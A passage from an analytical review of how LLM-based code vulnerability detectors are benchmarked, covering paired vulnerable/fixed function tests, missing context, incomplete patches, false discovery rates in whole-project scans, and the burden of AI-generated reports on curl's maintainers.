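A smaller study on Python code found a weaker signal under a harder test. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on four types of flaw and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The probes for five models ranked 61% to 67% of the pairs correctly. The models gave the same written verdict on both sides of 72% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. When the models reasoned first and Wiryadi measured the strength of their "yes" instead of using the written verdict, the probe was significantly better for only one of the five. In preliminary runs on types of flaw found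 mainly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance.

### Reporting advice, and results on newer models

Cichoń and Dmitruk advise researchers to publish all four pair outcomes, the net score and its interval, alongside what the null model would score. They advise against publishing only F1 or accuracy for single functions, and against ranking two models unless the interval around the difference between them excludes zero. They also want a fixed verdict line that a program can read, and a figure for how often a judge disagrees with it.

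They acknowledge several limits to their results. All the pairs are C or C++, and most come from public sets that the models may have seen in training. Nobody measured how well people do on the same pairs, and some of the functions can't be judged without the surrounding code. The most important limit for comparing models is that they used only one prompt.

Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) show in *MetaVul* how much different instructions can change a detector's results. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, using the detector's results on 202 pairs as feedback, and then tested the best versions on 430 PrimeVul pairs not used in the rewriting. The detector still saw one function at a time and had no tools.

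Their results for GPT-4o on all 435 pairs are detailed enough to apply Cichoń and Dmitruk's advice. The reversed share and the net score are calculated from the published rates.

| GPT-4o | P-C | P-R | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 17.0% | 12.9% | 57.9% | 53.8% | 4.1 |
| Rewritten instructions | 23.7% | 14.0% | 42.8% | 33.1% | 9.7 |

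False alarms fell by 21 points and detections by 15. The new pair-correct share is almost exactly what a random program with the same flag rate would get (23.5%), so on its own it is not evidence of improvement. The higher net score is better evidence, but both net scores have intervals of more than ±5 points, so the gain could be luck. Ceka and colleagues also picked this version because it had the highest accuracy of those they had tried on GPT-4o, which probably inflates its results slightly.

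A change in flag rate alone is unlikely to explain the gains on newer models. Instructions developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the pair-correct share of Claude Opus 5 by 14.7 points, from roughly 21% to 36% based on the reported ratio of 1.7. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 25.8 points and reached about 39%. A program that ignores the difference between the vulnerable and fixed versions can expect at most 25% at any flag rate, so both models must have recognised many of the fixes.

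With Cichoń and Dmitruk's prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 8% of their 5,705 pairs right and flagged both pieces of code in 82%. The pairs were different, but the gap is far larger than any effect Cichoń and Dmitruk measured for answer length or how the verdict was read. Shahriar and colleagues found that a sentence or two about authors or risks changes little besides how often a model flags code, but instructions on how to analyse the code can evidently do more.

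*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash with and without reasoning. GPT-5.5 did best, and DeepSeek without reasoning did worst. The study counted a detection only if the report described the actual flaw. Counting every report as a detection would have matched human reviewers' judgments for only 58% of GPT-5.5's reports and 35% of Qwen's. When a flaw depended on code that the patch didn't change, adding that code raised the share of correct pairs by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

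## Missing context, and fixed code that may not be safe

In the C program with the 64-byte block, the copy is dangerous only if a name longer than the block can reach it. If another function already cut every name to 40 characters, the missing length check would be harmless. An auditor given only the function with the copy can't check for this. Most of the pair tests so far gave the model a single function to judge, so some of the answers counted as false alarms may have been reasonable guesses about code the model wasn't given.

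### What a single function can settle

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) measured how often this problem arises. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading every function with its patch and any CVE report. They judged that 151 of the 300 functions were the source of a flaw, and that a reader could not have identified the flaw in any of those 151 from the function alone.

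One of these functions divides a size by a number called `num_splits`, so it crashes if a caller passes zero. Nothing in the function shows whether that can happen. Across the datasets, 40% to 47% of the flaws, like this one, depended on the values a caller passes in, and 43% to 52% depended on what another function does. Most of the rest depended on global settings or type declarations.

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

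Missing context can therefore lead even a reasonable auditor to score low on pairs. Suppose a function makes five assumptions about its inputs, an attacker can break only one of them, and the patch adds a check for that one. An auditor that reports every unchecked assumption will flag both versions, for five reasons before the patch and four after it. An auditor that assumes callers pass valid inputs will clear both. Both approaches are reasonable when the auditor can't see the callers, but neither gets any pairs right.

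Risse and colleagues set a strict standard, however, by asking whether a reader could be sure. A reviewer who can't be sure can still make a good guess, since a copy with no length check is more suspicious than a copy with one. Their labelling rule also made dependence on callers more likely, because when either a function or its caller could have added the missing check, they counted only the function as vulnerable.

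Missing context is also a better excuse for some false alarms than for others. The 90 safe functions in the study were not repaired versions of vulnerable ones. In a repaired function, the evidence that the old flaw is gone is usually visible in the code. For example, no caller can get a 70-byte name past a check that rejects every name too long for the block. An auditor that flags some other input may be making a reasonable guess, but one that reports the old overflow has usually misread the code.

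Unpaired tests have the opposite problem, because a model can do well on them without understanding the code. Risse and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone. It scored an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published model scored 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best scored 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11. Paired tests remove most of this shortcut because the two versions of the code in each pair share nearly all their words.

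Risse and colleagues suggest letting auditors decline to answer, but point out that an honest auditor would then decline nearly every time. A more useful suggestion is to have the auditor state the conditions under which the function would be vulnerable. A tester could then check those conditions against the real program.

### Supplying the surrounding code

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, argue that missing context is the main reason models look so bad at recognising patches. (They are a different group from the one behind OpenVul.)

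Their example is a function that assembles an incoming message piece by piece. Its length counter could hold only numbers up to 65,535, so a longer message made the counter start again from zero, and the program reserved too little memory. The patch gave the counter a larger type. When GPT-4o was given only the patched function, it flagged that the call to `erealloc`, which enlarges the memory block, might fail and return an empty pointer. C's standard `realloc` can do that, but this project's `erealloc` shuts the program down instead. The concern was reasonable, but GPT-4o reported it as a definite vulnerability without having the code for `erealloc`.

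The group's benchmark, CORRECT, contains 2,000 pairs from 364 projects and 99 CWEs. Along with each function, the model gets the functions it calls, the functions those call, and the relevant types and global variables. This extra code averages about 13,200 tokens, compared with 1,600 for the function itself. It doesn't include the callers, although Risse and colleagues found that many flaws depend on them. The model also gets hints based on the known flaw. Comments mark the lines connected with it, and the prompt names the CWE and includes an instruction to concentrate on those lines.

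The researchers ran 13 models on 400 of the pairs. With only the function and a plain verdict, most models were right 50% to 55% of the time. Under CORRECT, DeepSeek-R1 was right 67% of the time, a net score of 34, and got 37% of pairs right. Its precision was close to 0.8, but it found only about half of the flaws. The best F1 was about 0.7 for incorrect calculations, such as integer overflows, and 0.48 for badly handled exceptional conditions.

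These figures depend heavily on the scoring. GPT-4o acted as the judge and accepted a detection only if the model named the real cause. On fixed code, it counted a false alarm only if the model claimed that the repaired flaw remained or objected to a line the patch had added. It didn't count reports of other flaws. In the stricter of two scoring modes, when the model reported an unrelated flaw, the tester told it to ignore that flaw and look again, up to four times, but the unrelated report still didn't count against the model.

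Suppose a model flags all 100 vulnerable functions and all 100 fixed ones. It identifies the right cause for 40 of the vulnerable functions and still reports the repaired flaw in 10 of the fixed ones.

| | Plain verdict | CORRECT's rule, without asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 100 | 40 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% |

The same answers look useless under one scoring rule and fairly good under the other. The better score reflects a real ability, since the flaw appears in this model's reports four times as often when the code contains it. But a developer would still receive a report on every fixed function.

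The group's main comparison therefore changes both the context and the scoring. The researchers also tested context with plain verdicts, which would separate the two effects, but they base their conclusions on the main comparison. Other evidence suggests that context alone helps less than they claim. Lu and colleagues' models also saw the surrounding code, including callers, but their plain verdicts were barely better than guesses. Sun and colleagues found that extra code helped only with flaws that depended on code outside the patch.

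Li, Xu and colleagues also looked at why models still raised false alarms under these conditions. They read the answers for 37 fixed functions on which DeepSeek-V3 had disagreed with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

| | False alarm only from DeepSeek-V3 | False alarm only from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the patch | 6 | 2 |
| Saw the patch but thought it insufficient | 10 | 19 |
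| Total | 16 | 21 |

In six of its 21 false alarms, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning and then reversed it. The researchers emphasise that only 9.5% of these errors came from overlooking the patch, but that is two functions out of 21. The sample also leaves out functions that both models got wrong, and the scoring had already removed complaints about unrelated flaws. Within these limits, the result agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that faulty reasoning about visible code is more common than invention. Missing context is a weak explanation for most of these errors, because the models were given the patch and much of the surrounding code.

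Larger models were clearly better under CORRECT, which gives models context and checks their reasons. When models saw only the function and were graded only on their verdicts, one with 8 billion parameters scored about as well as one with 671 billion.

### Letting the model look for itself

An agent can fetch the code it needs instead of relying on what a tester selected. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* with JitVul, a benchmark of 879 CVEs from PrimeVul. Each function in a pair comes with a snapshot of its whole project. Their agent could request the names of a function's callers and of the functions it calls, as well as the full code of any function. For comparison, they gave models either the function alone or the function plus a few callers and called functions that a program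 had picked for their similar wording.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o, in percent.

| What GPT-4o received | F1 | Pair-correct |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| Function only, told to reason step by step | 62.2 | 15.0 |
| Function and related functions | 63.3 | 1.0 |
| Function and related functions, told to reason step by step | 62.6 | 18.7 |
| Agent with search tools | 57.8 | 17.6 |
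| Agent with search tools, told to reason step by step | 58.1 | 19.1 |

The first row has the best F1 and the joint worst pair score, because GPT-4o was flagging nearly everything.

Yildiz and colleagues conclude that the agent's search for context helps it tell vulnerable code from fixed code, but the table shows a larger effect from reasoning. Adding related functions without asking for reasoning changed nothing, while asking for reasoning without adding any code raised the pair score by 14 points. The agent writes down a thought before every action, so it reasons even when not asked to. Once all three setups reasoned step by step, the agent scored only 4 points higher than the model that saw one function, and less than a point higher than the model with related functions.

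Even the agent's 19% may reflect little skill. The researchers put precision at around 50% for every method, which implies a net score near zero. If the agent's precision was exactly 50%, its F1 of 58 means it flagged about 69% of the functions, and flagging 69% at random would get about 21% of pairs right. If its precision was 53%, its net score would be about 7.

JitVul's pairs are also less tightly controlled than PrimeVul's. The fixed version comes from the project at the time of the fix, but the vulnerable version comes from the commit that last changed the function before then, which may be much older. The surrounding code can therefore differ in ways unrelated to the flaw. This might help explain a strange result in the appendix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 16 billion parameters, got 69% of pairs right when it received related functions, worked examples and an instruction to reason. GPT-4o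 got 19% with the same prompt. Yildiz and colleagues credit the smaller model's training on code. I would want to see the result repeated before accepting that explanation, especially since DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got only 11% right without the related functions.

In one of their cases, a program that captures network traffic remotely let an outsider supply a web address where it expected the name of a local device. GPT-4o on its own reported a buffer overflow in both the vulnerable and fixed versions, although the code limits the length of the input. The agent looked up the calling function for context, then flagged the vulnerable version for poor input validation and cleared the fixed one.

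The other function checks web addresses before a redirect, and its patch makes it reject backslashes. GPT-4o cleared the vulnerable version but flagged the fixed one, on the grounds that rejecting control characters and backslashes might not be enough. That objection applies even more strongly to the vulnerable version, so missing context can't explain the difference.

### Writing down what the code must guarantee

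The highest pair score on PrimeVul, 64%, belongs to a system called Phoenix. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, built it from open models with 9 and 14 billion parameters, which work in three steps:

1. One model compares the vulnerable and fixed functions, reads the CVE description and the developer's commit message, and cuts the code down to the lines that matter. The average function shrinks from about 5,300 characters to 900.
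2. Another model writes the rule that the fixed code obeys and the vulnerable code breaks. For the C program, the rule might be: given a 64-byte block, when a visitor enters a name too long to fit, then the function rejects it before copying.
3. A judge reads one version at a time and decides whether it obeys the rule.

Phoenix got 275 of 427 pairs right. It flagged 86% of the vulnerable functions and about 23% of the fixed ones, for a net score of about 63. Without the rule, the same judge got 85 pairs right, even though it still received the shortened code.

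Phoenix's second model must produce a rule that the fixed code passes and the vulnerable code fails, whereas a plain auditor has neither the fix nor the CVE description. Phoenix therefore has an easier task than the other systems, because it only checks whether a known repair is present. The rule puts the difference between the two versions into the judge's prompt, although Wang and Huang say this isn't leakage because the judge never sees the versions together. This advantage makes their comparison unfair to the systems that scored 19% and 21% by debating the code or looking up similar past flaws.

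They add that, in practice, the rules could come from a project's own tests, its security policies or a human reviewer. That would make Phoenix a real detector, but they didn't test this. It would be hard to write the right rule before anyone knows about the flaw. As it stands, the method could still be useful for checking whether an old copy of some software includes a particular fix.

In Phoenix, once a small model is given the rule to check, it can judge most pairs correctly from about 900 characters of code. So the function's text usually shows whether the repair is there. A plain auditor lacks information about which of the function's many assumptions an attacker can break, and Risse and colleagues argue that this often depends on the callers.

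Even with the rule, the judge failed on about a third of pairs. In one PHP function, a loop was supposed to stop when a number fell below zero, but the number's type couldn't hold negative values, so the loop condition was always true. The judge accepted this condition as a valid boundary check.

### Fixes that left the flaw in place

Another objection to pair tests is that the fixed code may not be safe, which would make the answer key wrong. Linux developers once patched a flaw in the XFS file system by rejecting any count above a maximum, but the count could be negative, and a negative count passed the check. A second patch followed 18 days later. Several of AISLE's models had wrongly claimed that FreeBSD's repaired function had this same problem. The claim would have been right about the first XFS patch, but a pair test built on that patch would have counted it as a false alarm.

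Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, looked for such cases among 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches, and read all 1,646 that had more than one patch. Most had harmless reasons for this, such as repairing several versions of the same software. But 641 had an incomplete first fix, and in 119 a fix had introduced a new bug. Together these make up at most about 3% of the CVEs, but the count leaves out follow-up fixes that received their own CVE number and incomplete fixes that nobody has noticed, so the true number of faulty fixes must be higher. Qi and colleagues warn researchers not to treat code as safe just because someone has patched it.

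The easiest precaution for test builders is to look for later patches. Of the 518 incomplete fixes whose timing the study reports, developers completed 336 within a day and all but 37 within a month. Linux's history also suggests that this check will always miss a few incomplete fixes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) counts 11 kernel fixes that missed some of the original defects and 15 that repaired them wrongly or introduced new defects. It also reports newly discovered cases.

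A stronger precaution is to attack the fixed code and see whether the attack still works. Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) did this for JavaScript packages in *x.js*. Each vulnerability in their collection comes with an exploit, a program that prepares the package, attacks it and checks for damage. The check must find no damage before the attack and damage after it, and the exploit may cause the damage only through the package. The researchers then tried to run the exploits against patched versions for 947 vulnerabilities. The patch blocked the attack in 812 cases and failed to block it in 94, and the other 41 patched versions were unavailable or wouldn't install.

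The failures are about 10% of the patches that ran, but some may not be bad fixes. When a public notice didn't name a patched version, Afonso and colleagues searched the project's history for commits with words like "fix" or "security", so they will sometimes have tested the wrong commit. They report only two packages whose latest release was still exploitable despite a notice to the contrary.

Cichoń and Dmitruk assembled 5,705 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. For 1,541 of them, someone had reproduced the flaw by running the program. Most of these came from an existing archive of reproducible flaws, and the two researchers reproduced 133 themselves. Reproducing a flaw is good evidence that the original code is vulnerable, but an exploit that fails on the fixed code shows only that one particular attack no longer works. Afonso and colleagues say that a patch they call valid may leave other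 variants of the flaw open.

### Other flaws on the fixed side

A function can also contain an unrelated flaw after a complete fix. PrimeVul's annotators would not have noticed such flaws because they checked only the vulnerable functions. Wang and Huang found a clear case in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The same function appears twice in PrimeVul's test pairs, with a text similarity of 100%, once as the fixed side for one CVE and once as the vulnerable side for a later CVE. An auditor that gives the same answer to the same code must get one of them wrong. Wang and Huang found ten cases in which a function labelled fixed closely resembled one labelled vulnerable under a different CVE, though the similarity in some cases was as low as about 75%.

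They take this as evidence that security is relative, so the same code can be safe by one standard and vulnerable by another. A simpler reading is that the mruby function was vulnerable both times. The "fixed" label meant only that developers had repaired one of its flaws.

Wang and Huang also read Phoenix's 97 false alarms and judged that 17 of them, or 18%, raised genuine security concerns. In one function from QEMU, a developer had noted in a comment that the fixed code still needed to detect a buffer that was too short, the same problem Phoenix had flagged. In another project, Gpac, the patch enlarged a block of memory but also added an unchecked copy that could overflow it. Wang and Huang don't report that the projects' developers confirmed any of the 17.

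Hidden flaws are unlikely to explain most of the false alarms in pair tests. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, Grok 4.3 flagged 57% of the fixed functions and GPT-5.2 flagged 84%. For all those reports to be right, at least that many of the fixed functions would need another real flaw. If 18% of the reports were right, as in Wang and Huang's sample, the false-positive rates would be about 46% and 69%. The share of correct reports could be higher for Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.2, since they could report any flaw, while Phoenix's judge checked a single rule.

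## Counting false alarms in whole projects

When an auditor scans a whole project, the tester has no repaired version to compare with and no complete list of the project's flaws. Without that list, the tester can't calculate a detection rate. Instead, someone has to judge each report by reading or running the code. The usual measure is the false discovery rate, which is the share of reports that are wrong, or one minus precision. If 40 of an auditor's 50 reports are wrong, its false discovery rate is 80%.

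An auditor can get a rate of zero by reporting one obvious flaw and missing a hundred others. Like precision, the rate depends on how many flaws the code contains, so it rises as developers fix them, even if the auditor flags safe code as flawed no more often than before.

### Eleven tools on 24 projects

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 tools on recent versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. (This is a different team from those behind OpenVul and CORRECT.) Nine were in C or C++, including five parts of the Linux kernel, and 15 were in Java. The tools searched each project for one type of flaw, such as memory leaks.

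Two of the tools were general coding agents, which can open files and run commands. These were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were specialised systems that use a language model inside a fixed analysis procedure. The researchers ran these with their original models and again with GPT-5.4. The other four were conventional tools.

The researchers took up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and had Codex judge each one with access to the project's code. They checked 621 of its judgements and agreed with 94%. By this count, 5,896 of the warnings (91.5%) were false.

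The coding agents produced only 175 of the warnings, so that overall figure is weak evidence about them. Conventional tools produced 2,174, and a single specialised system, IRIS, produced 1,912 when it ran on GPT-4. The table shows each tool separately, with the specialised systems running on GPT-5.4. The totals add up the results for each project, and not every tool covered every project.

| Tool | Warnings | Judged | False |
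|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 44 | 44 | 20% |
| Claude Code | 131 | 131 | 79% |
| IRIS | 268 | 268 | 79% |
| RepoAudit | 453 | 414 | 95% |
| KNighter | 270 | 270 | 96% |
| INFERROI | 1,068 | 352 | 96% |
| LLMDFA | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| CodeQL | 6,874 | 829 | 85% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 345 | 345 | 86% |
| SpotBugs | 1,008 | 631 | 86% |
| Semgrep | 369 | 369 | 93% |

Codex gave 35 correct warnings and Claude Code 28, although Claude Code issued three times as many warnings overall. In a detection test on a separate set of 265 known vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 192 and Codex 165. A developer who chose by that score would have picked the agent whose warnings were wrong nearly four times as often.

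The small number of warnings is a bigger problem than Codex having judged its own warnings. With only 44 warnings, Codex's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, and each tool ran only once. Researchers checked up to five correct and five false warnings for each tool in each repository, and Codex never had more than five of either in one project. If they applied this limit to each project separately, people checked all 44.

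RepoAudit and Codex used the same model on the same nine C and C++ projects. RepoAudit was wrong in 395 of its 414 judged warnings, and Codex in 2 of its 22. This supports Fort's claim that the system around a model matters a great deal, although here Codex, the more flexible agent, did better than RepoAudit, which was built specially for security.

Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that Codex did better than Claude Code because it put more work into each warning, using its tools 32 times per warning compared with Claude Code's 21. This is weak evidence because Codex used its tools less overall, 1,415 times compared with 2,702, and has the higher ratio only because it gave so few warnings. The two agents also ran on different models.

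Claude Code cost less per warning than Codex, at $1.77 compared with $2.93, but more per correct warning, at about $8.30 compared with $3.70. These figures don't include the cost of paying a person to read the false warnings.

### Why the warnings were wrong

Two of the researchers read 355 warnings to work out a list of causes. The reading took more than 150 hours, or about 25 minutes per warning. Codex then assigned a main cause to each of the 5,896 false alarms.

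In 63% of the false alarms, the tool had misjudged what a piece of code does, for example by treating a harmless operation as a dangerous one. One model assumed that a variable named `new` held newly allocated memory and warned that it might be a null pointer. In another 15%, the tool had not followed the code far enough through other functions. Claude Code reported a memory leak in a Linux function that can fail without releasing some memory, but its caller releases the memory whenever that happens. In another 9%, the tool had overlooked a check or some other safeguard.

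The 63% is probably too high for most tools, because IRIS with GPT-4 accounts for 1,640 of those 3,734 false alarms and because the researchers looked for this cause first and assigned only one cause to each warning. Among Claude Code's 103 false alarms, 42% came from misjudging what code does, 19% from not following it far enough, 18% from overlooking safeguards and 15% from mistaking the order in which the code runs. In the text editor Vim, for example, a model treated two versions of a function as if they ran one after the other, but one is for Windows and the other for the Haiku operating system, and no copy of the program contains both.

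Most of these errors are wrong inferences about real code, as in the tests on single functions. But missing context is less of an excuse here, because Claude Code could have opened the calling function.

In a whole project, one mistake can also produce thousands of false alarms. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about the media software gpac, and 4,827 of them were about possible null pointers from functions that, by the project's conventions, never return one. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake about `erealloc`, but in a pair test the mistake counted only once.

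### Open-source benchmarks and one private product

Language models are trained on a lot of open-source code and public discussion of its flaws, so their false discovery rate could be higher on a company's private code. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues studied both kinds of code in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, a paper for the software-engineering conference ASE 2025. They compared five models on 100 known flaws in open-source Java projects and 35 in Teamscale, a commercial product with 1.7 million lines of code. Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes Teamscale.

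For each flaw, the models received the files that the developers later changed to fix it and had to name the functions that needed repair. Precision averaged 56% on the open-source flaws and 34% on Teamscale's, so the false discovery rate rose from 44% to 66%. The drop in precision was statistically significant for four of the five models.

The researchers attribute the difference to training data, but Teamscale may simply be harder. Access control accounted for 71% of its flaws, compared with 46% in the open-source set. This difference in mix can't be the whole explanation, because every model's precision also fell on access-control flaws alone. If training on public flaws were the cause, the models should also do worse on open-source flaws published after their training. Precision did fall for all five models on flaws recorded from 2023 onwards, but there were only 19 of these flaws, and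 none of the falls was statistically significant.

Neither rate is a good estimate for a full scan. Dozono and colleagues gave the models only files with a known flaw, which makes the task easier than searching a project where most files have none. On the other hand, they counted every report that didn't touch a repaired function as false, even if it described another real flaw. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind those of late 2026.

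### The FreeBSD kernel, file by file

After testing nano-analyzer on the one repaired FreeBSD file, AISLE ran it on the whole kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, and took ten hours. Fort reports that "hundreds" of findings passed the automatic review.

If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, the scan kept less than one finding per 35 files. This disproves the guess on Hacker News that a small model would flag nearly every file or none, at least for a model with a review stage.

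AISLE sorted the findings by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants. Some were real bugs. FreeBSD's NFS maintainer confirmed one, a missing fix for a calculation whose result the C language doesn't define. Another was a memory error in networking code that had gone unreported for about 26 years. Its severity was still undecided when Fort published the results.

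Fort rightly calls 30 to 40 reports for an entire kernel a manageable number to review, but AISLE chose to read only that many, and the scanner produced more. He gives neither the exact number of surviving findings nor the number of real bugs among those examined, so readers cannot calculate a false discovery rate. The findings with the highest confidence are also likely to be more accurate than the hundreds with lower confidence.

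### Confirming a report by running the program

A report is much easier to judge if it comes with an input that makes the program fail, which security researchers call a reproducer or proof of concept. In the C program with the 64-byte block, a 70-character name would work. The tester builds the program with the memory checker AddressSanitizer and enters the name, and the program stops at the copy. The tester then adds the length check and enters the same name, and the program rejects it.

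The crash in the old version shows that the overflow is real, and the fact that the fixed version doesn't crash suggests that the missing check was the cause. Each report thus gets its own small pair test, which is scored automatically. For a newly discovered flaw, the second half of the test can't be run until someone writes a patch.

The method works best for memory errors and for inputs that make a program crash or hang. It can cover other flaws if someone defines what damage to look for, as Afonso and colleagues did for JavaScript packages. For example, a test can detect that a login function admits the wrong person only if someone has stated who should be admitted.

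A report may be correct even if an attempt to reproduce the bug fails, because the flaw might appear only with unusual settings or timing. A bug that is reproduced may still not be a vulnerability, because the reproducer may call a function in a way that its documentation forbids, or the attacker may gain nothing from the crash. AISLE's reproducer for the 26-year-old FreeBSD bug made the real code overflow its memory, but whether an attacker could use the bug seemed to depend on the system's configuration.

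Someone also has to run the reproducer. Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, showed an invented report in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The report blamed a function that didn't exist and included a debugging session for a crash that never happened.

### What false alarms cost the curl project

For years, curl ran a bug bounty, paying outside researchers who reported vulnerabilities. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handled the reports. Three or four arrived each week through the website HackerOne. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, usually several to a report, and each assessment took from hours to several days. Most reports did not identify a security problem.

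A bounty rewards guessing in the same way as the exam that Kalai and colleagues describe. A correct report earned money, and the sender lost almost nothing by submitting a wrong one, especially once a language model could write it. Wrong reports took up the maintainers' time. In July 2025, Stenberg complained in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on his blog, that such reports were exhausting the team. curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project returned to HackerOne in March and that invented reports were no longer a problem. curl's current policy rules out any reward.

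Ending the payments may have helped, but the models were improving at the same time, so curl's experience can't separate the two causes.

The workload grew anyway. By late May, more than one report arrived per day, twice the rate of 2025, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a page of Stenberg's posts from that month. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours. The project took no vulnerability reports in July, as quoted in feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. One week in October brought about ten a day, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, which would take 20 hours of work a day even at two hours each.

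In response, the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public on 26 October, so that anyone could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls this a survival strategy.

The project can't ignore the reports, because some are right. curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that people had used AI for all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months, and that the reports were typically accurate but far too long. Their remaining weakness was telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, which he says human reporters are also bad at.

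Four scans of curl in 2026 show how large that weakness is. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI and presumably using its models, finished a week-long review, as Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. AISLE sent 29 reports in late August, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the results of the fourth scan, which came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects.

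| Scan | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 so far |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

These figures don't make a fair ranking. Trail of Bits listed issues of varying severity, and some may not have been claims of a vulnerability. AISLE's figures come from its own promotional article. Each later scan also searched code in which developers had already fixed the flaws found earlier. By November, the project had also raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability.

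The false discovery rate for the OSS Scanner reports depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. Of the 45 reported vulnerabilities, the maintainers accepted five and judged 36 to be "just bugs". Three were not bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The false discovery rate is 89% if every report that isn't a vulnerability counts as a false alarm, but 9% if only reports that describe no real problem count.

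The same distinction helps to reconcile these results with the claim by Anthropic's researchers that all 112 bugs Claude Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were genuine. The researchers were counting bugs, and by that standard 41 of OSS Scanner's 45 reports were genuine too.

All 45 reports came with reproducers, but running them did not settle whether the bugs mattered for security. Similarly, three of Mythos's four wrong reports in May described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth described an ordinary bug. The typical false alarm at curl therefore now describes the code correctly but exaggerates the danger, whereas it used to describe an invented bug.

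An exaggerated claim still takes maintainers' time, possibly more than an invented one, because they can't dismiss the report by finding that the function it describes doesn't exist. Stenberg considers OSS Scanner's reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

### How GitHub Security Lab filters its reports

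Establishing what the software is supposed to do before looking for flaws can reduce exaggerated claims. GitHub Security Lab does this in its AI audits. Peter Stöckli, a researcher there, described the process in an interview by Zorz (2026), *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*.

An agent first lists the software's components, the points where data can enter and the actions a user can take, and records the intended purpose of most of these. Stöckli gives the example of a function that runs commands. Some libraries provide such a function on purpose, so its existence isn't a flaw. It becomes a vulnerability if running commands is an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data reaches the function.

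The team began with flaws in logins and access rights, which crash tests tend to miss. Stöckli says language models are good at spotting inconsistencies, such as an entry point that lacks an access check when similar ones have it. The neighbouring code then shows who should be allowed in.

The team splits each audit into small tasks and tests different prompts against each other. It drops any instruction that doesn't measurably help, because newer models can do worse when a prompt prescribes too much. A researcher then checks every finding by hand before the team contacts a project, and each report includes a proof of concept. The team tries to weed out false positives itself so that maintainers don't have to.

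Stöckli says that 95% of the team's reports lead to a fix. That figure covers only reports that researchers had already approved, so it doesn't measure how often the agent itself is wrong. A fix also doesn't prove that there was a vulnerability, since curl's developers fix ordinary bugs too.

### Do pair scores predict the false discovery rate?

None of the main pair studies measured its auditors' false discovery rates in whole projects, and Li, Jiang and colleagues did not test their tools on pairs. It is therefore unknown whether an auditor that does well on pairs will produce fewer false reports about a project.

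The closest thing to a comparison comes from nano-analyzer with GPT-OSS-20b. It did not report the repaired FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's test, but almost all of its findings in clearbluejar's scan were false. A tool can therefore correctly report nothing about one repaired flaw and still give many false reports elsewhere.

A model's flag rate on pairs is probably a poor predictor of how much it will report in a project. When Cichoń and Dmitruk asked GPT-5.2 about one function at a time, it flagged 84% of the fixed ones. Codex, running on the later GPT-5.4, gave three warnings about 3.9 million lines of Linux network drivers, and all three were judged correct. Codex had to search for one type of flaw and choose what was worth reporting, which is a very different task from answering yes or no about every function.

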